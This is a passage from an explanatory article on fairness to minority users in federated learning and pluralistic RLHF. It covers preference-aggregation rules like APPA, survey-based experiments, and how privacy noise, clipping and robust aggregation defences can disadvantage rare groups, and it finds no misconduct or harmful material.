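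This becomes the average as $\alpha$ approaches 0, the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, and the maximum as $\alpha$ rises towards infinity. Park and colleagues chose the family because it meets standard conditions from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. For example, all groups count equally, and adding the same amount to everyone's scores never changes which answer wins. When $\alpha$ is negative, moving some reward from a well-served group to a badly served one raises the total.

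APPA gives each group its own weight, based on how well the model has served it so far. The server keeps a running score $h_g$ for each group, made up of 80% of its previous value and 20% of the group's average score in the latest batch. The weights and the combined reward are

$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}},\qquad \ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Bigr).$$

A group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The formula resembles Park and colleagues' but behaves differently. Because its weights are positive and add up to 1, the result is close to an ordinary weighted average in which badly served groups count more.

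Suppose a user asks how to care for an ageing parent, and three groups score four possible answers. APPA's running scores are 0.8 for groups A and B and 0.6 for group C.

| Answer | A | B | C | Average | $\alpha=-5$ | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a care home | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Pay for carers at home | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
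| List the options without advice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Have the parent move in | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Each rule chooses a different answer. The average favours the care home, which A and B like and C dislikes. Setting $\alpha$ to −5 favours paid carers, a compromise. The minimum favours the list, which no group likes much. APPA favours having the parent move in, because C has done badly so far. If all three groups had the same running score, APPA would choose the care home, as the average does. APPA therefore works more like taking turns than compromising on each question.

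APPA returns to the plain average when its fairness index reaches 0.99. For each question, this index is $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. This is Jain's index in another form, so it also stays close to 1 when scores differ moderately between groups. If the mean score is 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.08 is enough to remove the protection for badly served groups.

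In APPA, as in q-FFL, a group can gain influence by exaggerating how badly the model serves it. If a group lowers all its scores by 0.2, APPA eventually multiplies its weight relative to the other groups by 7.4. Under the plain average, the same change has no effect, because every answer loses the same amount. Park and colleagues design charges that make honest reporting each rater's best strategy, but a chat service seems unlikely to charge its users for giving their opinions.

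### Tests on survey answers

No survey covers every question, so scoring new answers requires a way to predict a group's preferences. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) built a predictor that takes a few of a group's past survey answers and estimates what share of the group would choose each option on a new question. They trained it with FedAvg, weighting each group by its amount of data. It matched groups' real answers about 4% better than a predictor trained on pooled data, with almost the same evenness across groups. It also converged in 46% fewer rounds, but each of its rounds included six local passes, while each round of pooled training was a single pass over the data.

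Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (December 2025) used this predictor in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* to compare the average, minimum and maximum rules with an early form of APPA. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, treating each country as one client. The model had to either predict the share of people who would choose each option or rank the options by popularity.

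One of the paper's three ways of scoring rankings was the Borda score, which gives credit for each option in exactly the right place, with more credit for higher places. With four options, the places are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a random ranking scores 0.25 on average. When this score was the reward, the adaptive rule had the best average across countries, at 0.61, followed by plain averaging at 0.58 and the minimum rule at 0.53. For the worst-served country, plain averaging was slightly ahead at 0.47, followed by the adaptive rule at 0.45 and the minimum rule at 0.44. The paper reports that the adaptive rule had the best worst-country result, but the figure it quotes, 0.61, is the average across countries in its results table. The three rules were almost equally good at predicting shares.

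The broader APPA study of April 2026 tested models from three families, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on the international questions and on a US survey divided by demographic group. The next table gives Borda scores for the ranking task. The first figure in each cell is the average across groups, and the second is the score for the worst-served group. "Majority labels" means ordinary training on the most common answer to each question, which each model went through before RLHF.

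| Data and model | Starting model | Majority labels | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma 2B | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama 3B | 0.363 / 0.351 | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen 0.6B | 0.326 / 0.277 | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
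| US groups, Gemma 2B | 0.383 / 0.255 | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama 3B | 0.364 / 0.231 | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen 0.6B | 0.334 / 0.218 | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improved worst-group alignment by up to 28% over averaging. The 28% comes from the first row, where the worst-served country scored 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. But the starting model already scored 0.434 for its worst-served country, so APPA improved on it by 6%. The gap between APPA and averaging is large mostly because averaging lowered the worst-served country's score.

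On the US data, APPA's advantage for the worst-served group mostly disappeared. The minimum rule did slightly better than APPA for that group with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma and Qwen, plain training on majority labels did better than any of the three rules. The differences were small, and many scores were close to those of random rankings of four options.

APPA did better at predicting shares, with the highest average and the highest worst-group score in five of six comparisons. For Gemma on the international data, the worst-served country scored 0.843 with APPA, 0.812 with averaging and 0.808 with the minimum rule. The exception was the smallest model on the US data, where the minimum rule averaged 0.823 and APPA 0.780.

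Training on majority labels lowered Gemma's average ranking score on the international data from 0.461 to 0.339. Srewa and colleagues say this happened because the training neglected minority groups' rankings. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the worst-served country's score fell by about as much as the average. Majority labels also identify only the top option and leave out the order of the rest, which may have hurt the rankings for every country. The same training raised the average in the other five rows.

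### What the survey tests leave out

Each country counts equally, whatever its population. India has roughly fifty times as many people as Australia, so each Australian has about fifty times the influence of each Indian. The "majority" in these experiments is a majority of countries, so a populous country with unusual opinions can be in the minority.

The effect of weighting groups equally also depends on how the groups are defined. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of research on representing diverse preferences, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence without anyone changing their mind. In the example about the ageing parent, suppose the survey divides group C into two groups with identical scores. The average for the care home falls from 0.67 to 0.55, and the average for having the parent move in rises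 from 0.50 to 0.60, so the winning answer changes. The US groups also overlap. A white Republican man in the South belongs to at least four of them, and his opinions count in each.

A country's score, like a hospital's average, can also hide poor results for its minorities. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the correct total of 50%.

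The task differs from helping users. The prompts ask the model what "a typical group" would choose from a fixed list, without naming a country, so the same forecast is judged against every country's answers. Someone who asks a chat assistant about Germany's influence in the EU probably wants an explanation rather than a prediction of survey results, so a model could get better at these forecasts without giving users better answers.

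The scores are also circular, because the PluralLLM predictor supplies the target preferences for both training and the final evaluation. If FedAvg has pulled the predictions for an unusual country towards those for other countries, the language model will learn the distorted preferences and score well for matching them. Scoring the finished models against real survey answers, where they exist, would show how serious the problem is.

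### Can one model express several views?

A language model has an option that a single keyboard setting lacks, which is to present several views in one answer. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims, which are related but not interchangeable:

- *Overton pluralism* means covering the range of views that people actually hold.
- *Steerable pluralism* means following a particular perspective when the user asks for it.
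- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as people in a population would give it.

Covering the range of views, like adding slots to a keyboard, answers part of the minority's complaint. On a contested question, minority users see their view, and the main drawback for majority users is a longer answer. But this does not help when the model has to do one thing, such as write an email in a particular tone. It may also serve someone who wants advice poorly, as with the list of options for the ageing parent. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found four that met their criteria for testing coverage of views. None of the four examined coverage for a particular country or demographic group.

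A model that gives each answer in proportion to the share of users who want it is useful for simulating a survey but serves individuals badly. If 90% of users want one answer and 10% want another, this model satisfies a minority user 10% of the time. It satisfies 82% of all requests, while a model that always gives the majority's answer would satisfy 90%.

A model can also score well on matching a group's shares of answers while missing a minority's view. Suppose 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. As Wu and Bodhwani note, the model misplaces only a tenth of the probability but leaves out the view of one person in ten. This prediction would score about 0.94 on APPA's main measure for the international data, above the 0.861 average of APPA's best model.

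Following a stated perspective comes closest to giving minority users what they want, and it requires no separate model for each user. However, they have to keep asking for what majority users get by default, unless the assistant remembers. The model also has to represent the perspective accurately. Wu and Bodhwani warn that naming a demographic group may produce a stereotype, and that a change in the answer does not show that it changed in the right direction. Users avoid some of this risk by describing what they want instead of naming their group.

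### Preferences that a model should not meet

The case for serving minorities better does not cover every preference they might have. For example, a small group may want an assistant to insult another group or help with violence. The *PluralLLM* paper notes that balancing openness to diverse values with the exclusion of harmful ideologies "remains largely unaddressed".

None of the combination rules can distinguish a group that wants abuse from one that wants answers in its own dialect, because their only inputs are scores. Under averaging, the majority will usually outvote either group if it is small. The minimum rule protects both, so if a hostile group gives every respectful answer a low score, that group's scores determine which answer wins.

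The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, about what people want for themselves, from *external* preferences, about what other people should get. Wanting short answers, or recipes that follow religious rules, is a personal preference, and meeting it has little effect on others. Wanting the assistant to withhold those recipes from others is an external preference, and a complaint about unequal service is no reason to meet it. The distinction is incomplete, since a request for help making a weapon may express a personal preference and still endanger others. Questions of fact also need separate treatment. A group that holds a false belief about a vaccine may deserve an explanation that seriously addresses its worries, but it has no claim to a false answer.

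Any such limits should apply to majorities too. The Pew questions cover religion, race and ethnicity, and a country's most common opinion on these may be hostile to some of its residents. When each client is a whole country, the minimum rule could even work against those residents. If most people in one country strongly dislike an answer that helps a religious minority, that country's low score could keep the answer from everyone, including that minority.

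An operator could remove unacceptable answers before combining the scores, so that no group's votes can bring them back. But someone has to decide which answers are unacceptable, and could easily mistake an unusual preference for a harmful one. Frank health advice for gay men, for instance, might look unacceptable to reviewers in some countries but essential to the men who ask for it. If most reviewers came from the majority, they would reintroduce the bias that the fairer combination rule was meant to remove.

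## What privacy and security protections do to minority users

Reweighting and conflict-removal rules work on updates as the clients computed them, but real keyboards apply several protections first. Differential privacy shortens long updates and adds noise to the total, and secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In systems that guard against sabotage, the server may also discard some updates. People with unusual data can lose the most from these protections, but they also have the most to gain, because unusual text is the easiest to trace back to the person who typed it.

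### Clipping moves the average towards a vote

*Clipping* scales any update longer than a set limit down to that limit. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the phones in a round and its updates have length 5, while the majority's have length 0.5. Without clipping, the minority's weighted pull on the shared model is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the majority's is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the minority slightly outweighs the majority where the two disagree. A limit of 1 reduces the minority's pull to 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and does not change the majority's, which is then more than four times as large.

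Long updates often come from people the model serves badly, so clipping them removes part of the signal that would have corrected the model. Heavy typists also send long updates, so clipping can help light typists when they are the minority.

In the one-parameter example, where 90% of users prefer 0 and 10% prefer 1, suppose every phone takes one local step per round and clips any gradient longer than $c$ to length $c$. With a limit of 1.8 or more, clipping does not change the result, and the shared value settles at 0.1. With a lower limit, the two groups' contributions cancel when $0.9\times 2w=0.1\times c$, so the shared value settles at $w=c/18$. A limit of 1 gives 0.056, and a limit of 0.2 gives 0.011. As the limit approaches zero, so does the shared value, because each phone then contributes only a direction and the larger group wins as it would in a vote.

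*Adaptive clipping*, a common technique, can push the limit towards zero by itself. It adjusts the limit to follow the typical length of the updates, so engineers don't have to guess it. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, used the method to estimate the average of a dataset with 60% of its points near 0 and 40% near 1. The correct answer is 0.4. The rule adjusted the limit so that about half of the gradients would exceed it. Once the estimate moved towards 0, the majority's gradients became short, and only the minority's 40% still exceeded the limit. Since 40% is less than half, the rule kept lowering the limit until the estimate reached 0.

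A developer could set the rule to clip only 10% of the gradients, but this requires some idea of how small the minority is, and such extreme cut-offs are harder to estimate reliably. Zhao and colleagues instead set a minimum for the clipping limit. They tested it on two image datasets, one with a rare class and one with classes that are easily confused. Accuracy on the worst-served class was more than 10 percentage points higher than with adaptive clipping without a minimum, and 5 points higher than with a well-chosen constant limit. These experiments used pooled data and clipped each example's gradient rather than each phone's update, so the gains on phones could differ.

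Raising the limit preserves more of the minority's updates but adds more noise to the whole model, because the noise that differential privacy requires is proportional to the limit.

### How many phones it takes to match the noise

The *noise multiplier* is the standard deviation of the noise that the server adds to the sum of the updates, divided by the clipping limit. Daly and colleagues report a multiplier of 7.38 for an English keyboard model trained in Google's older system, with 6,500 phones per round. One phone can move the sum by at most the clipping limit, so about seven phones (0.11% of a round) must send updates of the maximum size in the same direction to match the typical noise in that direction.

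This calculation is simplified. A phone's update reflects everything its owner typed, so only part of its length supports any one pattern. If that part is a tenth, matching the noise takes 74 phones instead of seven. However, a consistent signal grows 100-fold over 100 rounds, while independent noise grows only tenfold, so an average of 0.74 phones per round would be enough instead of the original seven. Google's training algorithm also correlates the noise between rounds so that some of it cancels. The model can therefore still learn a rare pattern despite the noise, but it needs more phones or more rounds.

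Differential privacy can protect individuals without hiding small groups. A number, $\varepsilon$, measures its strength, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for rare failures. For ten people, the limit is roughly $e^{10\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the limit is about 2.7 for one person and about 22,000 for ten, so the guarantee allows a model to learn a great deal from ten people who write alike. Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that these limits for groups are too weak to explain the losses seen in experiments. The losses come from how training methods use clipping and noise, so a better method could reduce them without weakening anyone's privacy.

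Google's system based on trusted execution environments (TEEs) provides the same privacy as its older system with less noise. For the English model, trained for 5,000 rounds, it needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, where the older system would have needed 9.54. Hiding a phone's owner takes less noise when the phone contributes less often. The new system held all 11.8 million uploads before training began, so it could schedule each one to be used at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the older system, a phone might contribute eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between.

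By the same rough calculation as before, this lowers the number of phones needed to match the noise in one round from between nine and ten to about five. That may help rare patterns, but Daly and colleagues did not test whether it does. An operator can instead use the improvement to strengthen privacy. In Daly and colleagues' live test, the new model that matched the existing one had a privacy budget a third as large, meaning that its guarantee permitted a third as much total leakage.

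The same arithmetic affects languages with few speakers. Training for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each takes 32.5 million contributions. Gboard has 16.6 million phones for Portuguese in Brazil and 0.83 million in Portugal, so to train a separate model for each country, each Brazilian phone would have to contribute about twice and each Portuguese phone about 39 times. Under the simplest accounting, in which the noise grows with the square root of a phone's contributions, the model for Portugal would need about 4.5 times as much noise as Brazil's for the same privacy guarantee. Google could reduce the extra noise by using fewer rounds or fewer phones per round, but this would also reduce accuracy. Giving a small population its own model prevents a larger population from dominating the training, but each person's data is then mixed with data from fewer people, which makes it harder to protect.

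### From digits to keyboards

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) first showed that differential privacy can widen gaps in accuracy, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s. Clipping or noise alone lowered this to 93%. Using both lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%.

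The lengths of the gradients suggest why clipping and noise do so much harm together. With noise alone, the rare digit's gradients are long enough to stand out, and with clipping alone, even short gradients add up. When both were applied, the rare digit's average gradient was still 110 units long after 60 passes over the data, a sign that the network was far from fitting it. Clipping cut each gradient to a length of 1, and the noise was almost as large.

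They found similar effects for darker-skinned faces, which appeared in 500 of the 30,000 training images, and for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 tweets. Size was not the only factor, since in a test on wildlife photographs the private model still recognised reptiles well, although they were a fairly small class.

One experiment used federated learning to train models to predict the next word, with 80,000 Reddit users as clients and 100 of them taking part in each round. Models with and without privacy protection both reached about 18% accuracy, but the private ones used a smaller range of words. The paper's introduction reports that users with bigger vocabularies lost the most, but in the results the private model was worse for users with 500 to 1,000 different words and about equal for those with the largest vocabularies. It was much better for users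 with tiny vocabularies, mostly because the researchers had replaced emojis and rare words with a single placeholder that is easy to predict.

The noise was also very weak. The paper's formula gives a noise multiplier of about 0.01, so a single phone's full update would have been about 100 times as large as the noise in its direction. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about a keyboard with strong privacy, where the noise is larger but each round includes many more phones.

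Later work found exceptions. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that the minority did not always lose more accuracy on two datasets about people's income and occupation, although in another test accuracy fell by 7 points for well-represented classes and by 68 for an underrepresented one. The paper suggests that the outcome also depends on the model, the privacy method and how complex each group's data are. On pictures of clothing, Zhao and colleagues found that weakening privacy by adding less noise sometimes did not help the worst-served class, or even harmed it, because training increasingly favoured the classes the model already handled well.

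People for whom a private model is less accurate may also get less privacy from it. The stated $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on everyone's privacy loss, and many people's data leak less than it allows. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate $\varepsilon$ for each training example and found that groups with lower accuracy generally had higher values. On photographs of faces, the average $\varepsilon$ was 35.1% higher for the ethnic group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Simulated attacks to identify whose data the model had trained on showed a similar pattern.

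### Privacy against reweighting

Differential privacy makes it harder to help the affected users by giving them more weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the usual privacy calculation no longer holds if training counts some examples more than others. If the server multiplies a badly served phone's update by 5 and then clips it, clipping may remove the extra weight. If it clips first and then multiplies, one phone can move the sum five times as far as before, and the noise has to be five times as large for everyone.

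Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, analyse a related problem in which several servers train a classifier that must be private and also limit the difference in positive predictions between groups. They divide the classifier's error into the error any classifier would have, the error added by privacy, the error added by fairness without privacy, and the further error added by achieving fairness privately. Because of this last part, an operator cannot work out the combined effect of privacy and fairness on error by measuring each one separately.

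Personalisation avoids some of these effects, because a model that a phone fine-tunes for its owner and never shares reveals nothing to the server and so needs no clipping or noise. But minority users with little text gain least from fine-tuning, so they would still depend on how well the shared model learned rare patterns despite the noise added during training.

### Honest clients mistaken for attackers

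Anyone who controls a client can send updates designed to damage the shared model. Many defences assume that most clients are honest and that honest updates resemble one another. Three common ones work like this:

- The *median* replaces the average of each parameter with the middle value among the clients.
- The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
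- *Krum* measures how far each client's update is from its nearest neighbours and rejects the most isolated ones.

In the one-parameter example with fully trained phones, the median is 0, and it would still be 0 if 49% of users preferred 1. A trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom tenths also gives 0, because the top tenth is exactly the minority. Both defences remove the minority's influence completely without labelling anyone an attacker.

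*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports Touat and colleagues' finding that standard defences can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly members of minority groups. In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (2025), Rance and Svoboda show how this happens in a very small example, where six honest clients learned a logical rule with two inputs. One client held a combination of inputs that none of the others had. Without a defence, the shared model was right every time. With Krum or the trimmed mean, each set to remove one suspect, the model was right on 50% of the data from the client with the unique combination and 100% of everyone else's.

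The experiment used data chosen to produce this result, so it doesn't indicate how often the result occurs. On census records divided at random, the trimmed mean widened the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data by about 2 points, and Krum widened it by about half a point.

They also argue more generally that no defence of this kind can be completely reliable. The server receives updates but not the data behind them, and an update that teaches the model a rare but correct answer in one task could be identical to one that teaches it a wrong answer in another. A defence that screens only for unusual updates must treat both alike, so it will either reject some honest clients or accept some attacks. Removing defences altogether would not solve the problem for minorities, because an attacker can also aim to make the model perform badly for a particular group.

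Few studies measure false alarms, in which a defence rejects an honest client. *FedCAP* (2024), a defence that gives each client a customised model, rejected no honest clients in most of its tests. On two datasets, it detected none of the malicious clients in one type of attack, but the honest clients' models lost less than 1% in accuracy on average because the method had kept the malicious updates largely separate from theirs. Personalisation may therefore reduce the need to reject unusual clients, since a client that affects few other models does less harm if it is malicious. Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for minority users of a deployed system.

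An overall rejection rate could also be misleading. If a defence wrongly rejects 1% of honest clients, and they all come from a group that makes up 2% of the population, that group loses half its updates. Institutions whose updates are rejected can lose payments and suffer damage to their reputation. Taik and colleagues argue that developers should weigh these harms against those an undetected attacker could cause.

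Phones are less exposed to this problem than hospitals or banks, because the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A keyboard operator that uses secure aggregation must rely mainly on clipping to limit attackers. However, a trusted execution environment could run these three methods on hidden data, so the problem may return as training moves to servers.

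Little research has tested privacy noise and these defences together. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, tested both in a system that detects attacks on computer networks. They divided the data at random among ten simulated clients, so the minorities were rare types of network attack rather than users. The server combined the clients' updates by taking their median. Without differential privacy, the detection rate for the worst-detected type was 0.750 times that for the best-detected type, and this ratio fell to 0.205 with strong privacy ($\varepsilon=1$).

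That drop is uncertain because the rarest type had only five examples. At $\varepsilon=1$ the model detected one of them, which is enough to produce a ratio of about 0.2. In an earlier run, detection had almost completely failed because the training steps were too large for so much noise, and smaller steps restored most of the overall performance. Some of the apparent effect of privacy protection may therefore come from poor tuning. Since every run in the comparison used the median, the experiment also can't show how much of the remaining drop the defence caused.

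### Failures that nobody notices

The third effect is to limit what an operator can find out. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot tell which clients sent updates that opposed the majority's. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, argue that this creates a distinct category of failure in large pretrained models that many clients adapt to their own data, usually by training adapters. When such a model starts to work badly for some people, the privacy protections also remove the information that would reveal the problem.

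They describe six silent failures:

| Source | Failures |
|---|---|
| Skewed or noisy local data | Larger gaps between demographic groups; confidence that no longer matches accuracy |
| Combining adapters that disagree | Larger gaps between clients; loss of general abilities or safe behaviour |
| Gradual change after deployment | Poor results outside a client's own field; slow decay of safety and reliability |

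*Fairness collapse* is the failure closest to the problem of minority users. A model has it if its performance varies far more between clients after federated training than before, and by more than real differences between the clients would justify. Average results can easily hide it, because halving accuracy from 16% to 8% for 2% of users would lower the average by only 0.16 percentage points.

Oh and Bui also rated twelve benchmarks, six for federated learning and six for the trustworthiness of centrally trained models. None of the federated benchmarks directly measured growing gaps between demographic groups. Several of the centralised ones did, but they require unrestricted access to the model. The paper acknowledges that the ratings involve judgement.

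The paper is a taxonomy and a review of benchmarks, and does not measure any deployed system. It gives good reasons to expect that failures could go unnoticed, but no evidence of how often they do. Without secure aggregation, an operator could see individual updates but might still not know whom it serves badly. The updates would show whose updates differ from the average, but finding out whose suggestions are wrong requires testing the model on people's own data.

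### Measuring results without identifying anyone

Phones can help a server measure how well a shared model serves each group without revealing any one phone's accuracy or group. Suppose each phone knows which of several groups its owner belongs to and measures the model's accuracy on the owner's recent text. It sends a list with two entries per group. For its owner's group, it enters the accuracy and the number 1, and for every other group it enters zeros. Secure aggregation adds up the lists so that the server sees only the totals. The server then divides each group's total accuracy by its number of phones to get the group's average.

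Differential privacy makes a model's accuracy hardest to measure for small groups. Suppose the server sums the accuracy scores of a group's phones, each between 0 and 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the total. The group's average accuracy will typically be off by 0.1 percentage points if the group has 10,000 phones, but by 10 points if it has 100, which is too much to detect anything but a very large gap between groups.

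Google already computes totals of this kind. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which TEEs calculate totals by category from phones' uploads, with differential privacy. Calculating these totals is the system's main use in production so far. The analyst can list the categories beforehand or let the system find them in the data. For an audit of minorities, listing them is probably safer, because methods that discover categories generally drop those with too few records. The paper presents the system as a way to study how people use AI tools, and doesn't compare accuracy between groups of users.

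The TEE system that trains Gboard's models can also run evaluation programs. It could compare a new model's results by dialect or region before release, and outsiders could see from the public log that such a program existed. An audit would reduce privacy somewhat, since every released figure reveals a little about the people whose data it draws on.

Identifying who belongs to which group may be the harder problem. Phones already hold some useful information, such as language settings, region and phone model. An operator could ask volunteers for their dialect or ethnicity and keep the answers on their phones. But people who distrust the operator may not answer, and if they are concentrated in one group, that group's results will come from a few unrepresentative members.

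Without any group labels, an operator can still find out how accurate the model is for the worst-served tenth of phones, though not who owns them, by having each phone report only the range its accuracy falls into. When phones have little text, chance makes accuracy look more uneven across phones than it is. If true accuracy were 16% for everyone and each phone tested 25 predictions, measured accuracy would still vary between phones with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

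Regulation gives operators reasons to run such audits but little guidance on how to run them. Oh and Bui note that governance frameworks increasingly require continuous monitoring of AI systems after deployment, but existing federated evaluation tools offer limited support for it. Tory and colleagues observe that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and its AI Act create a need for privacy, security and fairness together but do not specify how to achieve all three. Hospitals and banks are more likely than keyboard makers to face strict duties, because the AI Act concentrates on uses such as medical devices and credit scoring. The GDPR also restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion and health, which is some of the data that an audit by group would need.
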